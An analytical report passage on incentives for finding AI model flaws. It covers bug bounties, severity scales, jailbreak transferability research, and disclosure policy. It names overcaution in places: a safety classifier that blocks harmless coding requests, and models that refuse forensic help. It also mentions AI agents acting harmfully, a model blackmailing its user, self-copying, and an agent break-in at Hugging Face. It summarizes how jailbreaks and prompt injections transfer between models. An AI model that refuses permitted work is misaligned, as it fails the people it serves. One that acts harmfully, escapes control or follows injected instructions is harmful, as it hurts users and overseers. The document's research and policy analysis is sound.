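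Anthropic, however, responded publicly by opening a new program for outsiders to report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, promising the government earlier access to its most capable models, and starting work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. A developer receiving less public attention might respond differently. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. Even asking for outside advice may have hurt Anthropic. Kahn cites a report in which an unnamed source suggested that the company's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", had contributed to the controls.

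A penalty gives the best incentive when it rises with the harm a flaw could do. This penalty seems to have depended on other things too. An official told Axios that other companies' models fell short of Mythos, so the government did not see them as national security threats, although Anthropic found that several could reproduce the result. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and had sued over its designation as a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied any connection. But if developers believe that political relations affect the penalty, they will spend on lobbying some of the money they might have spent on testing.

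### Blocking too much

A developer can also protect itself by making its model refuse more requests. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that every US developer now felt pressure to over-block to avoid being singled out by the government.

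Over-blocking appeals to developers because its harms are hard to see. A programmer whose request fails may lose twenty minutes, and a bug may stay in the software a little longer, but nobody reports either to the White House. Over-blocking can also make a developer's safety record look better without anyone learning more about the model. A blunt filter may stop a jailbreak that the developer never found, but it may also hide a dangerous capability that a new jailbreak would later expose.

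But customers push back. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. It also said that Fable 5.1 could now look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Anthropic was therefore openly allowing much of what had led the government to act in June.

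Customers also objected to a rule that supported the search for flaws. Anthropic had required them to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could study and stop jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this did real harm to its relations with them. With Fable 5.1, it offered eligible customers a way to avoid that retention until it could roll out a new system that detects misuse while customers keep their own data. The rollout was due in phases from the fall. The fear of losing customers is central to the case for leaving the search to developers, but here customers wanted fewer interruptions and more privacy, and neither demand gives developers a reason to pay for more searching.

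### Amazon's mixed motives

Amazon's part in the episode supports the view in one respect. Neither Anthropic nor a charity seems to have paid for the test that mattered most. Amazon had its own reasons to look, since it sells Claude to its cloud customers and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) attributed more than half of Amazon's record quarterly profit to that stake. A company so exposed to Anthropic's failures might well pay for tests without waiting for someone else.

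Amazon also develops its own AI models, so it could gain from a competitor's trouble. The public evidence doesn't show which motive mattered. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every frontier model. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback, while Nolan found it unclear whether Amazon had begun the tests on its own initiative. The damage to Amazon's own investment makes simple sabotage less plausible and the warning somewhat more credible.

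Whatever Amazon's motive was, competitors are an uneven source of testing because they gain most by exposing flaws that their own products lack. If both products share a flaw, announcing it hurts both, so the competitor does better to fix its own model and keep quiet. Yet shared flaws are the ones where a single report would protect the most people. An investor has the opposite bias, since it wants the developer to learn of every flaw without the public finding out.

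### A model of the supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how strongly commercial motives encourage investment in safety when one company supplies a model and others build products on it. In its example, competing travel agencies use the same AI model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agency and the model's provider can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training data, which may come from red-teaming.

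The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each downstream firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game from the last stage backward. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

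a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how expensive accidents are. The provider supplies n units of safety data, the firm supplies k, and β sets how quickly more data helps. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it suits each firm's work less well than the firm's own data does. Each firm has a target for the total, k + n^ρ, and adds enough of its own data to make up any shortfall. If the provider supplies more, the firms supply less, but the total never falls.

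The firms set this target higher than they would if they decided together. Safer training lowers a firm's costs, which lets it take sales from the others. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but the other firms' losses mostly offset them. A firm's own benefit is larger than the industry's by a factor of (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ), where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their products are. With five firms, γ at 0.5 and β at 1, the factor is about 2.3, and the firms aim for 53% more safety than would maximize the industry's profit.

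The firms may still invest too little for society. Tsoy also calculates an optimum that includes customers' gains from lower prices. With the same numbers, it is 58% above the industry's optimum, and the firms fall slightly short of it. If their products are more alike, with γ at 0.8, they invest more than either optimum. Neither optimum counts the harm that accidents do to customers, which Tsoy treats separately.

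The provider is in a weaker position. Its safety work helps every firm, so a dollar it spends can do more than a dollar spent by any one of them. But it spends the money before bargaining starts, and each fee returns only part of the benefit. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, the provider captures half of the gain, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms keep adding their own data, the provider then buys only a quarter of the data the industry would want it to buy. The final products are no less safe, because the firms make up the difference, but five companies pay separately for work the provider could have done once. If the provider does all the safety work, buying too little data can make the products less safe.

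The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each bargains alone, so the market doesn't produce that joint payment. In Tsoy's analysis, adding competing providers lowers fees but doesn't change how much anyone invests. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider doesn't help either, because the provider then charges them more.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk. It assumes that accidents become rarer along a smooth curve as training data grows, as other AI model errors tend to, and that their cost rises in proportion to use. Its main results also rely on an approximation that holds only when accidents cost little compared with the firms' profits. A catastrophe might happen once or never, so no company could learn its frequency from past accidents, and the damage could exceed the value of everything a company owns.

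The losses would also fall on people outside the supply chain. A travel agency will pay more for a chatbot that gives better advice, because it loses customers when the advice is bad. But it does not lose bookings if the chatbot's model could also help someone attack a power grid, so it has no commercial reason to pay the provider to test for that ability.

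## The view that rewards are too small and too narrow

A developer may have little commercial reason to search for flaws that harm only third parties, but it can still offer to pay people who find them. On this view, developers offer too few of these rewards, and the rewards are too small to attract skilled searchers. The view draws on a long debate in software security about how to design a market for flaws.

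### Using a price to measure security

Schechter (2002) argued in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* that buyers might pay more for secure software but can't tell which product is more secure, so a developer gains little by improving its own. He proposed measuring the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost to anyone of finding and exploiting a flaw. A developer can put a lower limit on that cost by offering a reward for every new flaw and repairing each one until the reports stop. If a $10,000 reward then goes unclaimed, presumably nobody can find a flaw for less. The developer can also put an upper limit on a competitor's cost to break by buying one exploitable flaw in the competitor's product.

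FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding universal jailbreaks measure something similar without a market, and they show that a fixed reward can be far too high. Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $58 to break, so a standing offer of $50,000 for every universal jailbreak in a model like it would pay testers more than 800 times their costs.

Schechter proposed starting the reward low and raising it until someone reports a flaw. Suppose one tester can find a flaw for $20,000 and the next cheapest would need $30,000. With a rising reward, the cheaper tester has to report before the offer passes $30,000, because the other tester would then step in. The developer saves about $20,000 compared with a fixed reward of $50,000, and learns roughly what the flaw cost to find. But if the reward rises by $500 a day, the cheaper tester may wait 20 days to report the flaw, and attackers could find it in that time.

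Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, pointed out that this arrangement is really an auction with one buyer and many sellers, in which the price climbs until a seller accepts it. In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100 and drops back to $100 after each accepted report. It rises by $1 an hour (the text has $1 a day, but the sums use an hourly rate), so after 14 quiet days it stands at $436. The developer's total bill is at most

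vR₀ + rt,

where v is the number of flaws reported, R₀ the starting reward, r the rate of increase and t the length of the auction. With a starting reward of $10,000, an increase of $500 a day and six reports in 180 days, the developer pays no more than $150,000, whenever the reports arrive.

Ozment also considered how participants could cheat. A tester could report a flaw and then sell it to criminals, so Ozment would withhold part of the reward if attacks appeared before the repair. Testers could agree to wait for a higher price. An employee could plant a flaw and split the reward with a friend outside. The developer could have an accomplice report an old flaw whenever the reward grew uncomfortably large. Even an honest auction has drawbacks. The developer starts paying for reports it used to get for free, and a product with many repaired flaws can look worse than one that nobody has examined.

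Frontier models add further difficulties. Schechter expected developers to recover their costs by advertising a high cost to break, but a bank choosing a chatbot has no reason to pay extra because a biology jailbreak is expensive. The measure also assumes an attacker who wants money and would rather collect a safe reward than commit a crime, which does not describe a terrorist. Models also change every few months, so testers have little time to earn back the effort of learning how one behaves.

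### Bets, brokers and insurance

Rainer Böhme, another researcher in the economics of security, compared bounties and auctions with other kinds of market. One is the exploit derivative, which Anderson and Moore describe in *Information Security Economics* as a pair of tradable contracts. One contract pays a fixed sum if nobody finds a flaw in a program by a certain date, and the other pays if somebody does. If a contract that pays $100 on discovery trades at $30, traders think the chance of a discovery is about 30%.

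The price of a discovery contract changes from day to day and is informative even when nobody finds a flaw, but the developer can't use it to identify the flaw. Someone who finds a flaw could buy contracts cheaply and then publish the flaw, unless the contracts pay only for flaws that the developer hears about first. A contract on "a flaw in Fable 5" would also be pointless, because some trivial jailbreak almost certainly exists. Traders would need the contract to specify a method of proof, a severity threshold and a named judge.

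Insurance premiums can also indicate risk, since insurers slowly learn from claims. According to Anderson and Moore, insurers dislike risks that can hit many customers at once, such as a flaw in a widely used program. A flaw in a widely used AI model could do the same. Brokers, who buy flaws and share them with subscribers, tell the public little and may gain by leaking a flaw that harms non-subscribers.

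*The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (Financial Cryptography, 2006) quotes Böhme's conclusion that exploit derivatives and insurance were both acceptable, though derivatives give a more timely signal and insurance costs more to arrange. Böhme offered this only as a starting point for discussion. Neither instrument replaces a bounty, because someone still has to report the flaw to the developer. Anderson and Moore also mention the objection that all these markets may motivate more people to look for flaws. That should worry a developer less when it can block a jailbreak quickly.

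### What developers pay

AI developers' bounties are much simpler than these designs. The developer publishes a maximum reward and a list of eligible flaws, then decides how much to pay for each report.

| Program | Highest reward | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bio bounty | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge |
| OpenAI safety bounty | $7,500 | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked proprietary information, evasion of account controls |
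| OpenAI security bounty | $172,000, including bonuses | Conventional software flaws |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | $35,000 | A new universal jailbreak that yields detailed answers on biological threats |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | None announced | Cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 |
| Google AI bounty | $20,000 | Rogue actions, data leaks, model theft and similar security problems |

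The highest and most recent figure is OpenAI's maximum payout of $172,000. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that in November OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical software flaws. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for report quality and loyalty can add the rest. The base maximum had already risen from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

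OpenAI (2026) also doubled its biology reward in July, from $25,000 to $50,000. Reporting a flaw in OpenAI's software can still earn more than three times as much as reporting a universal biology jailbreak, and about 23 times the top safety reward, which Quinn reported for the technology site Digit. These prices fit the earlier worked example, since a break-in hurts OpenAI while an epidemic would mostly hurt other people. But they don't prove its point, because a serious software flaw may take longer to find, and other buyers may bid for it.

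Whether a $50,000 reward is generous depends on the odds of winning it. Suppose a researcher thinks that 200 hours of work would give her a 5% chance. The attempt is worth $2,500 on average, or $12.50 an hour. If she can earn $100 an hour elsewhere, the reward would have to be $400,000 to match that. Ten such attempts would take about a year of full-time work and leave her with about a 60% chance of earning nothing. That risk would probably deter someone with a mortgage, though a student hoping to impress an employer might still try.

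A developer can make the attempt more worthwhile without raising the top prize. If the same 200 hours also brought a 30% chance of a $10,000 partial award, the expected pay would be $27.50 an hour. OpenAI's biology program makes smaller awards for partial success, but at its discretion and with no published amounts, so researchers can't count on them when deciding whether to start. Anthropic's sliding scale has the same weakness, although Anthropic gives accepted participants free use of a version of its latest model, which lowers their costs.

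A developer that raises its rewards risks encouraging finders to delay their reports until the next increase. OpenAI reduced that risk in November by applying the new ranges to reports still awaiting a decision and topping up awards from the previous 30 days.

### Scope

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that existing programs are too narrow and should cover almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm. Google and OpenAI both exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public AI bounties, and universal biology jailbreaks qualify only for private programs. Anthropic has raised its rewards but narrowed what they cover. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or cybersecurity. A 2025 program offered $25,000 but left out cybersecurity, and by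 May 2026 the reward was $35,000 and covered only biology.

Other developers offered less when the Future of Life Institute compared seven of them in July 2025. Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data, and the comparison listed no program for xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

Developers keep the scope narrow mainly because they want to pay for flaws they can fix. OpenAI's security bounty excluded model safety issues when it opened in 2023 because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). OpenAI (2026) relaxed this in March with its public safety bounty, which pays for reports of several kinds of harm by AI agents. It may also reward flaws outside its list, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and the finder can name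 discrete steps to fix them.

A developer that pays only for repairable flaws avoids paying repeatedly for reports of the same problem. But it also leaves out the flaws it understands least, and an outside finder may be able to show that a model behaves dangerously without knowing how to retrain it. A smaller reward for well-documented problems with no known repair would fill some of that gap. An open offer to pay for every jailbreak could also be ruinous while jailbreaks remain easy to find, but a reward that rises over time and resets after each report would limit the expense.

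### Proof

OpenAI's safety bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. This rule excludes flukes, but also attacks that could succeed for an attacker who can repeat them. An attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. The forum post similarly objects that a terrorist group needs only one successful jailbreak, and suggests a much lower threshold, perhaps even a single case.

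A single successful attack seems too little evidence for a reward, since the developer would then have to investigate every odd transcript. The finder could instead report how often the attack succeeds over a fixed number of runs. Ten successes in 100 runs would show that the attack doesn't work only by chance, and the reward could rise with the success rate and the harm one success would do.

The biology programs have a clearer test. OpenAI sets a challenge in advance, and Anthropic gives accepted participants a list of harmful questions, then grades how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. This partly solves Arrow's problem of selling a secret, because both sides know beforehand what the finder must show. But finders will concentrate on the questions in the set. A jailbreak that failed on those questions but got the model to answer others on another dangerous subject might earn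 nothing.

### First finders and duplicates

Ozment would pay only the first person to report each flaw. The rule gives finders a reason to hurry, but it also adds to their risk. If the researcher in the earlier example has an even chance that someone else will report the flaw first, her expected pay falls from $12.50 an hour to $6.25. If other people are unlikely to find the same flaw, the rule gives the finder little reason to hurry, because she can safely wait for a better price.

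Duplicate jailbreaks are hard to define. Two finders may use different words to exploit the same weakness, and a developer that retrains its model against one jailbreak may not stop the other. Anthropic pays only for "novel" universal jailbreaks, but participants can't check whether a submission was judged fairly because the confidentiality terms hide what others have submitted. The developer could reduce suspicion by giving each secret report a digital timestamp and letting an outside judge compare any two reports in dispute.

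Duplicate reports are also useful to the developer. Suppose one tester finds 20 flaws and another independently finds ten, five of which the first also found. The first tester found half of the second tester's flaws, which suggests that they found about half of all the flaws, and that there are about 40. This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Still, a small payment for independent rediscoveries would buy information about how many flaws remain hidden. If the payment were large, friends would share their findings and all submit them to collect it.

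### Who may enter

According to research Ozment cites, attracting more competitors can help the buyer more than fine-tuning the auction. Ozment would therefore encourage testers to register but not require it, since any user may find a flaw by chance. OpenAI and Anthropic instead select applicants to their biology programs partly on experience. The forum post proposes a trial environment where people without credentials could demonstrate their skills.

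Bounty programs open to anyone have become more expensive to run. In July 2026 GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, split its bounty into a public and a private program after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Ozment's auction includes a small submission fee to discourage frivolous reports. A refundable deposit would do the same with less harm to honest finders. In biology, developers have another reason to screen people, because the test questions and successful answers may themselves be dangerous.

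A developer can also invite particular outsiders instead of letting anyone take part. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a security sprint in which researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would use OpenAI's models to challenge its defenses.

### Confidentiality

Participants in both biology programs must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* allows participants to say that the program exists and that they are in it. They may not describe a jailbreak they found without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They also may not reveal the test questions or details of the safeguards.

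Developers have a good case for keeping a flaw secret until they repair it. Publishing a universal jailbreak would give it to people who could not have found it themselves, and it might work on other developers' models too. Secrecy after the repair is harder to justify, though a published method may help attackers devise a variant. Continued secrecy also makes the reward smaller in practice, because a researcher who can't describe her best work has less to show an employer. Ozment wanted developers to credit testers publicly because many work for reputation as well as money.

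Secrecy also makes bounties a less reliable measure of security. An unclaimed $50,000 reward is weak evidence of security if outsiders don't know how many people tried, how long they spent and whether the developer rejected any serious reports. Developers could publish this information without revealing any prompts. They might still prefer to withhold the exact number of participants, since Ozment argues that testers find it harder to collude when they don't know how many rivals they have.

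### Who judges

A developer that decides whether to pay for a report has a conflict of interest, because it can call the report a duplicate or rate the flaw as less severe. Anthropic's program runs through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties, but Anthropic judges submissions by its own criteria and at its sole discretion. Its need for future reports limits how badly it can treat finders, although finders who have signed non-disclosure agreements can't easily compare their experiences.

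In Schechter's market, an independent party checks each report, ranks its severity and makes sure the developer pays. Ozment would also have that party hold the promised money in escrow. Because the party would know less about the product than the developer, testers would have to submit a working demonstration with each report. Such demonstrations suit software flaws and many jailbreaks. Judging an answer about virology would require cleared specialists and secure equipment, which could cost more than the reward for a minor finding. In such cases, the developer could make the initial decision and the independent party could hear only appeals.

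### A severity scale as a price list

An agreed scale of severity would make any judge's work easier. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with industry partners after the Fable 5 episode. The scale rates cybersecurity jailbreaks on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
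- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines an initial level of CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability gets CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Assessors can raise the initial level if it seems to understate the danger, for instance because no fix is expected soon, but they can't lower it.

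Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times as serious as the one below, so the levels could easily be converted into prices. If CJS-4 paid $50,000 and each level paid four times as much as the one below, CJS-3 would pay $12,500, CJS-2 about $3,100 and CJS-1 about $800. A finder could then estimate the reward before starting work, and two developers could pay similar amounts for similar flaws. But Anthropic designed the scale to help developers and governments talk about risk, and some of its rules would work badly for setting pay.

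Discoverability is the clearest problem. A technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. If developers set bounties by this scale, a careful researcher could earn less than someone who posted the same jailbreak online. Developers have reason to pay more for flaws that attackers could easily find, since those need fixing sooner, but they should not pay a finder less for keeping a flaw confidential. A bounty program could score how easily others would find the technique, whether or not the finder has published it, and refuse to pay for deliberate leaks.

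Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. Today the same result would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. A finder could lose her reward if a competitor released a more capable model while the developer was still considering her report. Measuring the gain against what was available on the date of submission would prevent that.

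The scale can also fail to reflect what a report is worth to the developer. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could reproduce what Amazon got from Fable 5, Amazon's bypass gave attackers no new capability and would probably rate CJS-0. A bounty based on the scale would then have paid nothing for a report that could have saved Anthropic from withdrawing its newest product. Severity also doesn't measure the cost of searching, and few people will look for a critical flaw that takes $400,000 of work to find if the bounty is $50,000.

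### Paying for misalignment and dangerous capabilities

Some misaligned behavior already qualifies for a reward. OpenAI's safety bounty covers agents that take harmful actions on their own initiative, if the finder shows plausible and material harm, and Google pays for rogue actions with a clear effect on security. The forum post proposes going further and rewarding the discovery of any harmful scheming, such as a model's attempt to blackmail its user. It also suggests that organizations offer bounties for showing that a feared behavior is possible, for example by getting a model in a controlled environment to copy itself and keep running without help.

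A determined searcher can make almost any model look bad by trying 10,000 scenarios and submitting the worst transcript. A bounty would therefore have to describe the forbidden behavior precisely and rule out prompts that ask for it or make it the only way to finish the task. After receiving a report, an independent judge could write new scenarios with the same essential features, run the model on them, and base the reward on how often the behavior recurred.

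Such checks become expensive when the behavior is rare. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, the judge needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 0.1%, the judge needs about 3,000 runs. If each run is a long task costing $20, the total rises from $3,000 to $60,000, which is more than the top biology reward. One sighting would still not establish the rate. Developers could lower the cost by giving the judge access to internal records of the model's behavior in ordinary use. Without such access, a bounty will mostly pay for reports of misalignment that is frequent and visible to outsiders.

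Rewards for finding dangerous capabilities need a different kind of target, because the finding depends on what people can do without the model. A developer could publish a specific claim, such as that its model does not help novices complete a certain laboratory task, and pay for evidence against it. The task would have to be a harmless substitute for the dangerous one, so that the program does not reward anyone for making a pathogen. The judge would also need to compare the results with those of a group using only ordinary tools.

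A $50,000 prize won't pay for that sort of study, since the participants' time alone in the eight-week biology trial was worth almost ten times as much. A developer could instead pay in stages, with a small award for a promising design, a grant to run the study and a bonus if the result replicates. The grant would pay the researchers even if they found nothing.

Böhme's paired contracts could also reward a null result. Suppose one contract pays if a controlled study shows by June that a model gives novices substantial help with the laboratory task, and the other pays if no such study appears. A researcher with good evidence that the model gives little help could profit by buying the second contract. But that contract would also pay if nobody ran a study, so the developer or another sponsor would have to fund one before anyone could infer much about the model from the price.

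## The view that knowledge of flaws is a public good

A developer's bounty pays a finder for what learning of a flaw is worth to that developer. If four other developers' models have the same flaw, those developers also gain from the discovery, as do the people whom the repairs protect, but none of them owe the finder anything. Those who treat knowledge of flaws as a public good conclude that larger bounties can't close the gap between what finders are paid and what their discoveries are worth, because no single buyer has a reason to pay for what everyone else gains.

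Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI safety as a whole in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They also describe club goods, which many people can use at once but the provider can withhold from outsiders, such as articles in a subscription journal. Knowledge of a newly found flaw starts out as a club good, shared only by the finder and the people she tells. Publishing it makes it a public good, which attackers can use too. Much of the disagreement about remedies concerns how many people should be told, and when.

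### How far a jailbreak carries

The argument depends on different models having the same flaws. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) provided the first strong evidence of this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used an automated search to find strings of text that made several small open models comply with many different harmful requests when added to those requests. They then tried the strings on closed models, whose inner workings they could not inspect. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% against Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude. One of the small models was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why OpenAI's models were so vulnerable.

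*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) offers a more general explanation, which is that different models represent requests internally in similar ways and some jailbreaks exploit those similarities. The more similar two models' representations are, the more likely a jailbreak is to transfer between them. The researchers increased transfer by training one model on another's harmless answers, so two models can share a weakness without sharing any safety training. They also warn that lenient judges, which count vague or useless answers as successes, greatly overstate transfer.

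Attacks built on small open models are now much less effective against leading closed ones. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 21% of the time. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested images made with a smaller Qwen model. GPT-5 complied with 26% of harmful requests with the image and 24% without it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often with the image than without. In *SoK* (2026), the attack that transferred best had an average success rate of about 43% across the models compared.

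Attacks that beat a well-protected model appear more likely to work on other models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to turn AI agents against their users with hidden instructions. All 13 models failed at least some of the time. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The overlap may be exaggerated because participants could reuse on one model what had worked on another. The competition also tested prompt injections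 rather than requests for forbidden information. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also found high transfer in an earlier contest and warned that different companies' systems could fail together.

A developer with strong safeguards therefore produces the reports that would help other developers most and gains the least from their reports. But developers with weak safeguards may not need those reports. FAR.AI estimates that anyone could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58, so the model was hardly less safe for lack of information. Free-riding should matter most among developers whose safeguards are about equally good, since each would otherwise have to pay a lot to find the same flaw.

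Even very similar models don't share all their flaws. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models based on 25 collections of training data. An earlier project, DataDecide, had trained three base models on each collection, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. The researchers gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. The attack template that worked best on one model, out of 91, was also the best on a model from another run in only 27% of pairs. Yet the prompts that most often broke one model broke its counterpart about 93% as often. A rival's report may therefore describe a real flaw in a developer's own model without describing its worst one. A developer's records of its own flaws may also lose some value whenever it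 trains a new model from scratch, though these models had at most a billion parameters and frontier models could behave differently.

### Five developers and one flaw

Suppose five developers share a flaw that would cost each of them $1 million, and that finding it costs $3 million. Together they stand to lose $5 million, which is $2 million more than the search costs. But a developer that pays for the search alone spends $3 million to save $1 million. If all five split the bill, each pays $0.6 million to avoid a $1 million loss.

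| Developers that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.6 million | $0.4 million | None left out |
| 4 | $0.75 million | $0.25 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| 2 | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million | $1 million |
| 1 | $3 million | −$2 million | $1 million |

Four developers could still profit from paying for the search, so each of the five would prefer to let the others pay. If two stay out, the other three only break even and may not fund the search. A contract that takes effect only if all five sign would remove the incentive to stay out, because a developer that refused would forfeit the $0.4 million. But it would also let any developer hold out for better terms.

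The result in this example depends on the flaw being certain to affect every developer and on the developers being the same size. If the flaw were certain to affect one developer but had only an even chance of affecting each of the other four, the expected loss would fall to $3 million and the five would gain nothing by searching together. If one developer stood to lose $4 million, it would pay for the whole search itself and let the others benefit. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to powerful states, which may provide some public goods out of self-interest. A market with one or two dominant AI companies might therefore search for shared flaws more than a market of many small ones.

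### When to publish

If a developer fixes a flaw in its own model and says nothing, users of rival models with the same flaw remain exposed. Publishing the flaw helps attackers until every affected developer has fixed it. Software companies and security researchers have argued about this tradeoff for decades. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected companies first and the public later, on an agreed schedule.

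In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) studied how long this protected period should last. They argue that its length affects how quickly and how well a company repairs a flaw, so a body acting in the public interest can use the threat of publication to reduce the total cost to society.

Suppose a developer can repair a flaw in T days for $9 million divided by T, so a faster repair costs more. Until the repair is finished, attackers who find the flaw on their own do $10,000 of damage a day, and the developer bears a ninth of it. Without outside pressure, the developer minimizes its own costs by taking 90 days, which brings the total cost to everyone to $1 million. A 30-day repair would minimize that total, at $600,000.

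Now suppose a coordinator will publish the flaw on day 30, and that publication would raise the damage to $100,000 a day until the repair is ready. Finishing a day later would save the developer less than $10,000 in repair costs but add about $11,000 to its losses, so it finishes on day 30. A ten-day deadline would be a mistake, because the developer would still take about 28 days and attackers would have the published flaw for more than two weeks.

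Many AI flaws cannot be fully repaired, which can reverse the advice to publish. If the best repair stops only half the attacks, and people keep using the model for 150 days after publication, attackers do at least $7.5 million of damage in that time. If nobody had published or repaired anything, attackers working on their own would have done only $1.8 million of damage over the full 180 days. A coordinator in this case would do better to tell the other developers privately and withhold the details from everyone else.

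Secrecy helps more when a flaw is harder to find. If an attacker could discover a jailbreak for $58, publishing it does little extra harm and warns customers who would otherwise trust the model. Open models complicate the disclosure schedule because a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. If the coordinator promises to wait for the slowest developer, that developer no longer has a deadline.

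Researchers differ in how much they publish about the attacks they find. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, then released their code with the paper. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models they tested. This protected users of closed models but gave outside researchers the attacks least useful for studying the best safeguards.

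### What finders pay

Someone who finds a flaw without a contract may be penalized as well as unpaid. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. It draws on *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* gives examples of terms that deter people, such as bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", either of which a company can interpret to cover ordinary testing.

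In July 2023 several AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. According to the Federation of American Scientists, few had done so almost a year later, and more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for protection.

The risk is greater for researchers without connections to the leading companies. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker said these researchers were afraid of losing their accounts, and perhaps their chances of a job at those companies. A well-known professor whose account disappears can call someone at the company, but a student usually can't. Someone who looks for flaws without pay has little reason to accept even a small chance of losing a tool she needs for her other work.

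Safeguards can also hinder people investigating a flaw. When the AI platform Hugging Face looked into the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, commercial models refused to help with the forensics, so its staff had to use an open model on their own machines. Disclose.io, a project that campaigns for security researchers, describes the case in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*.

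### Reporting the same flaw many times

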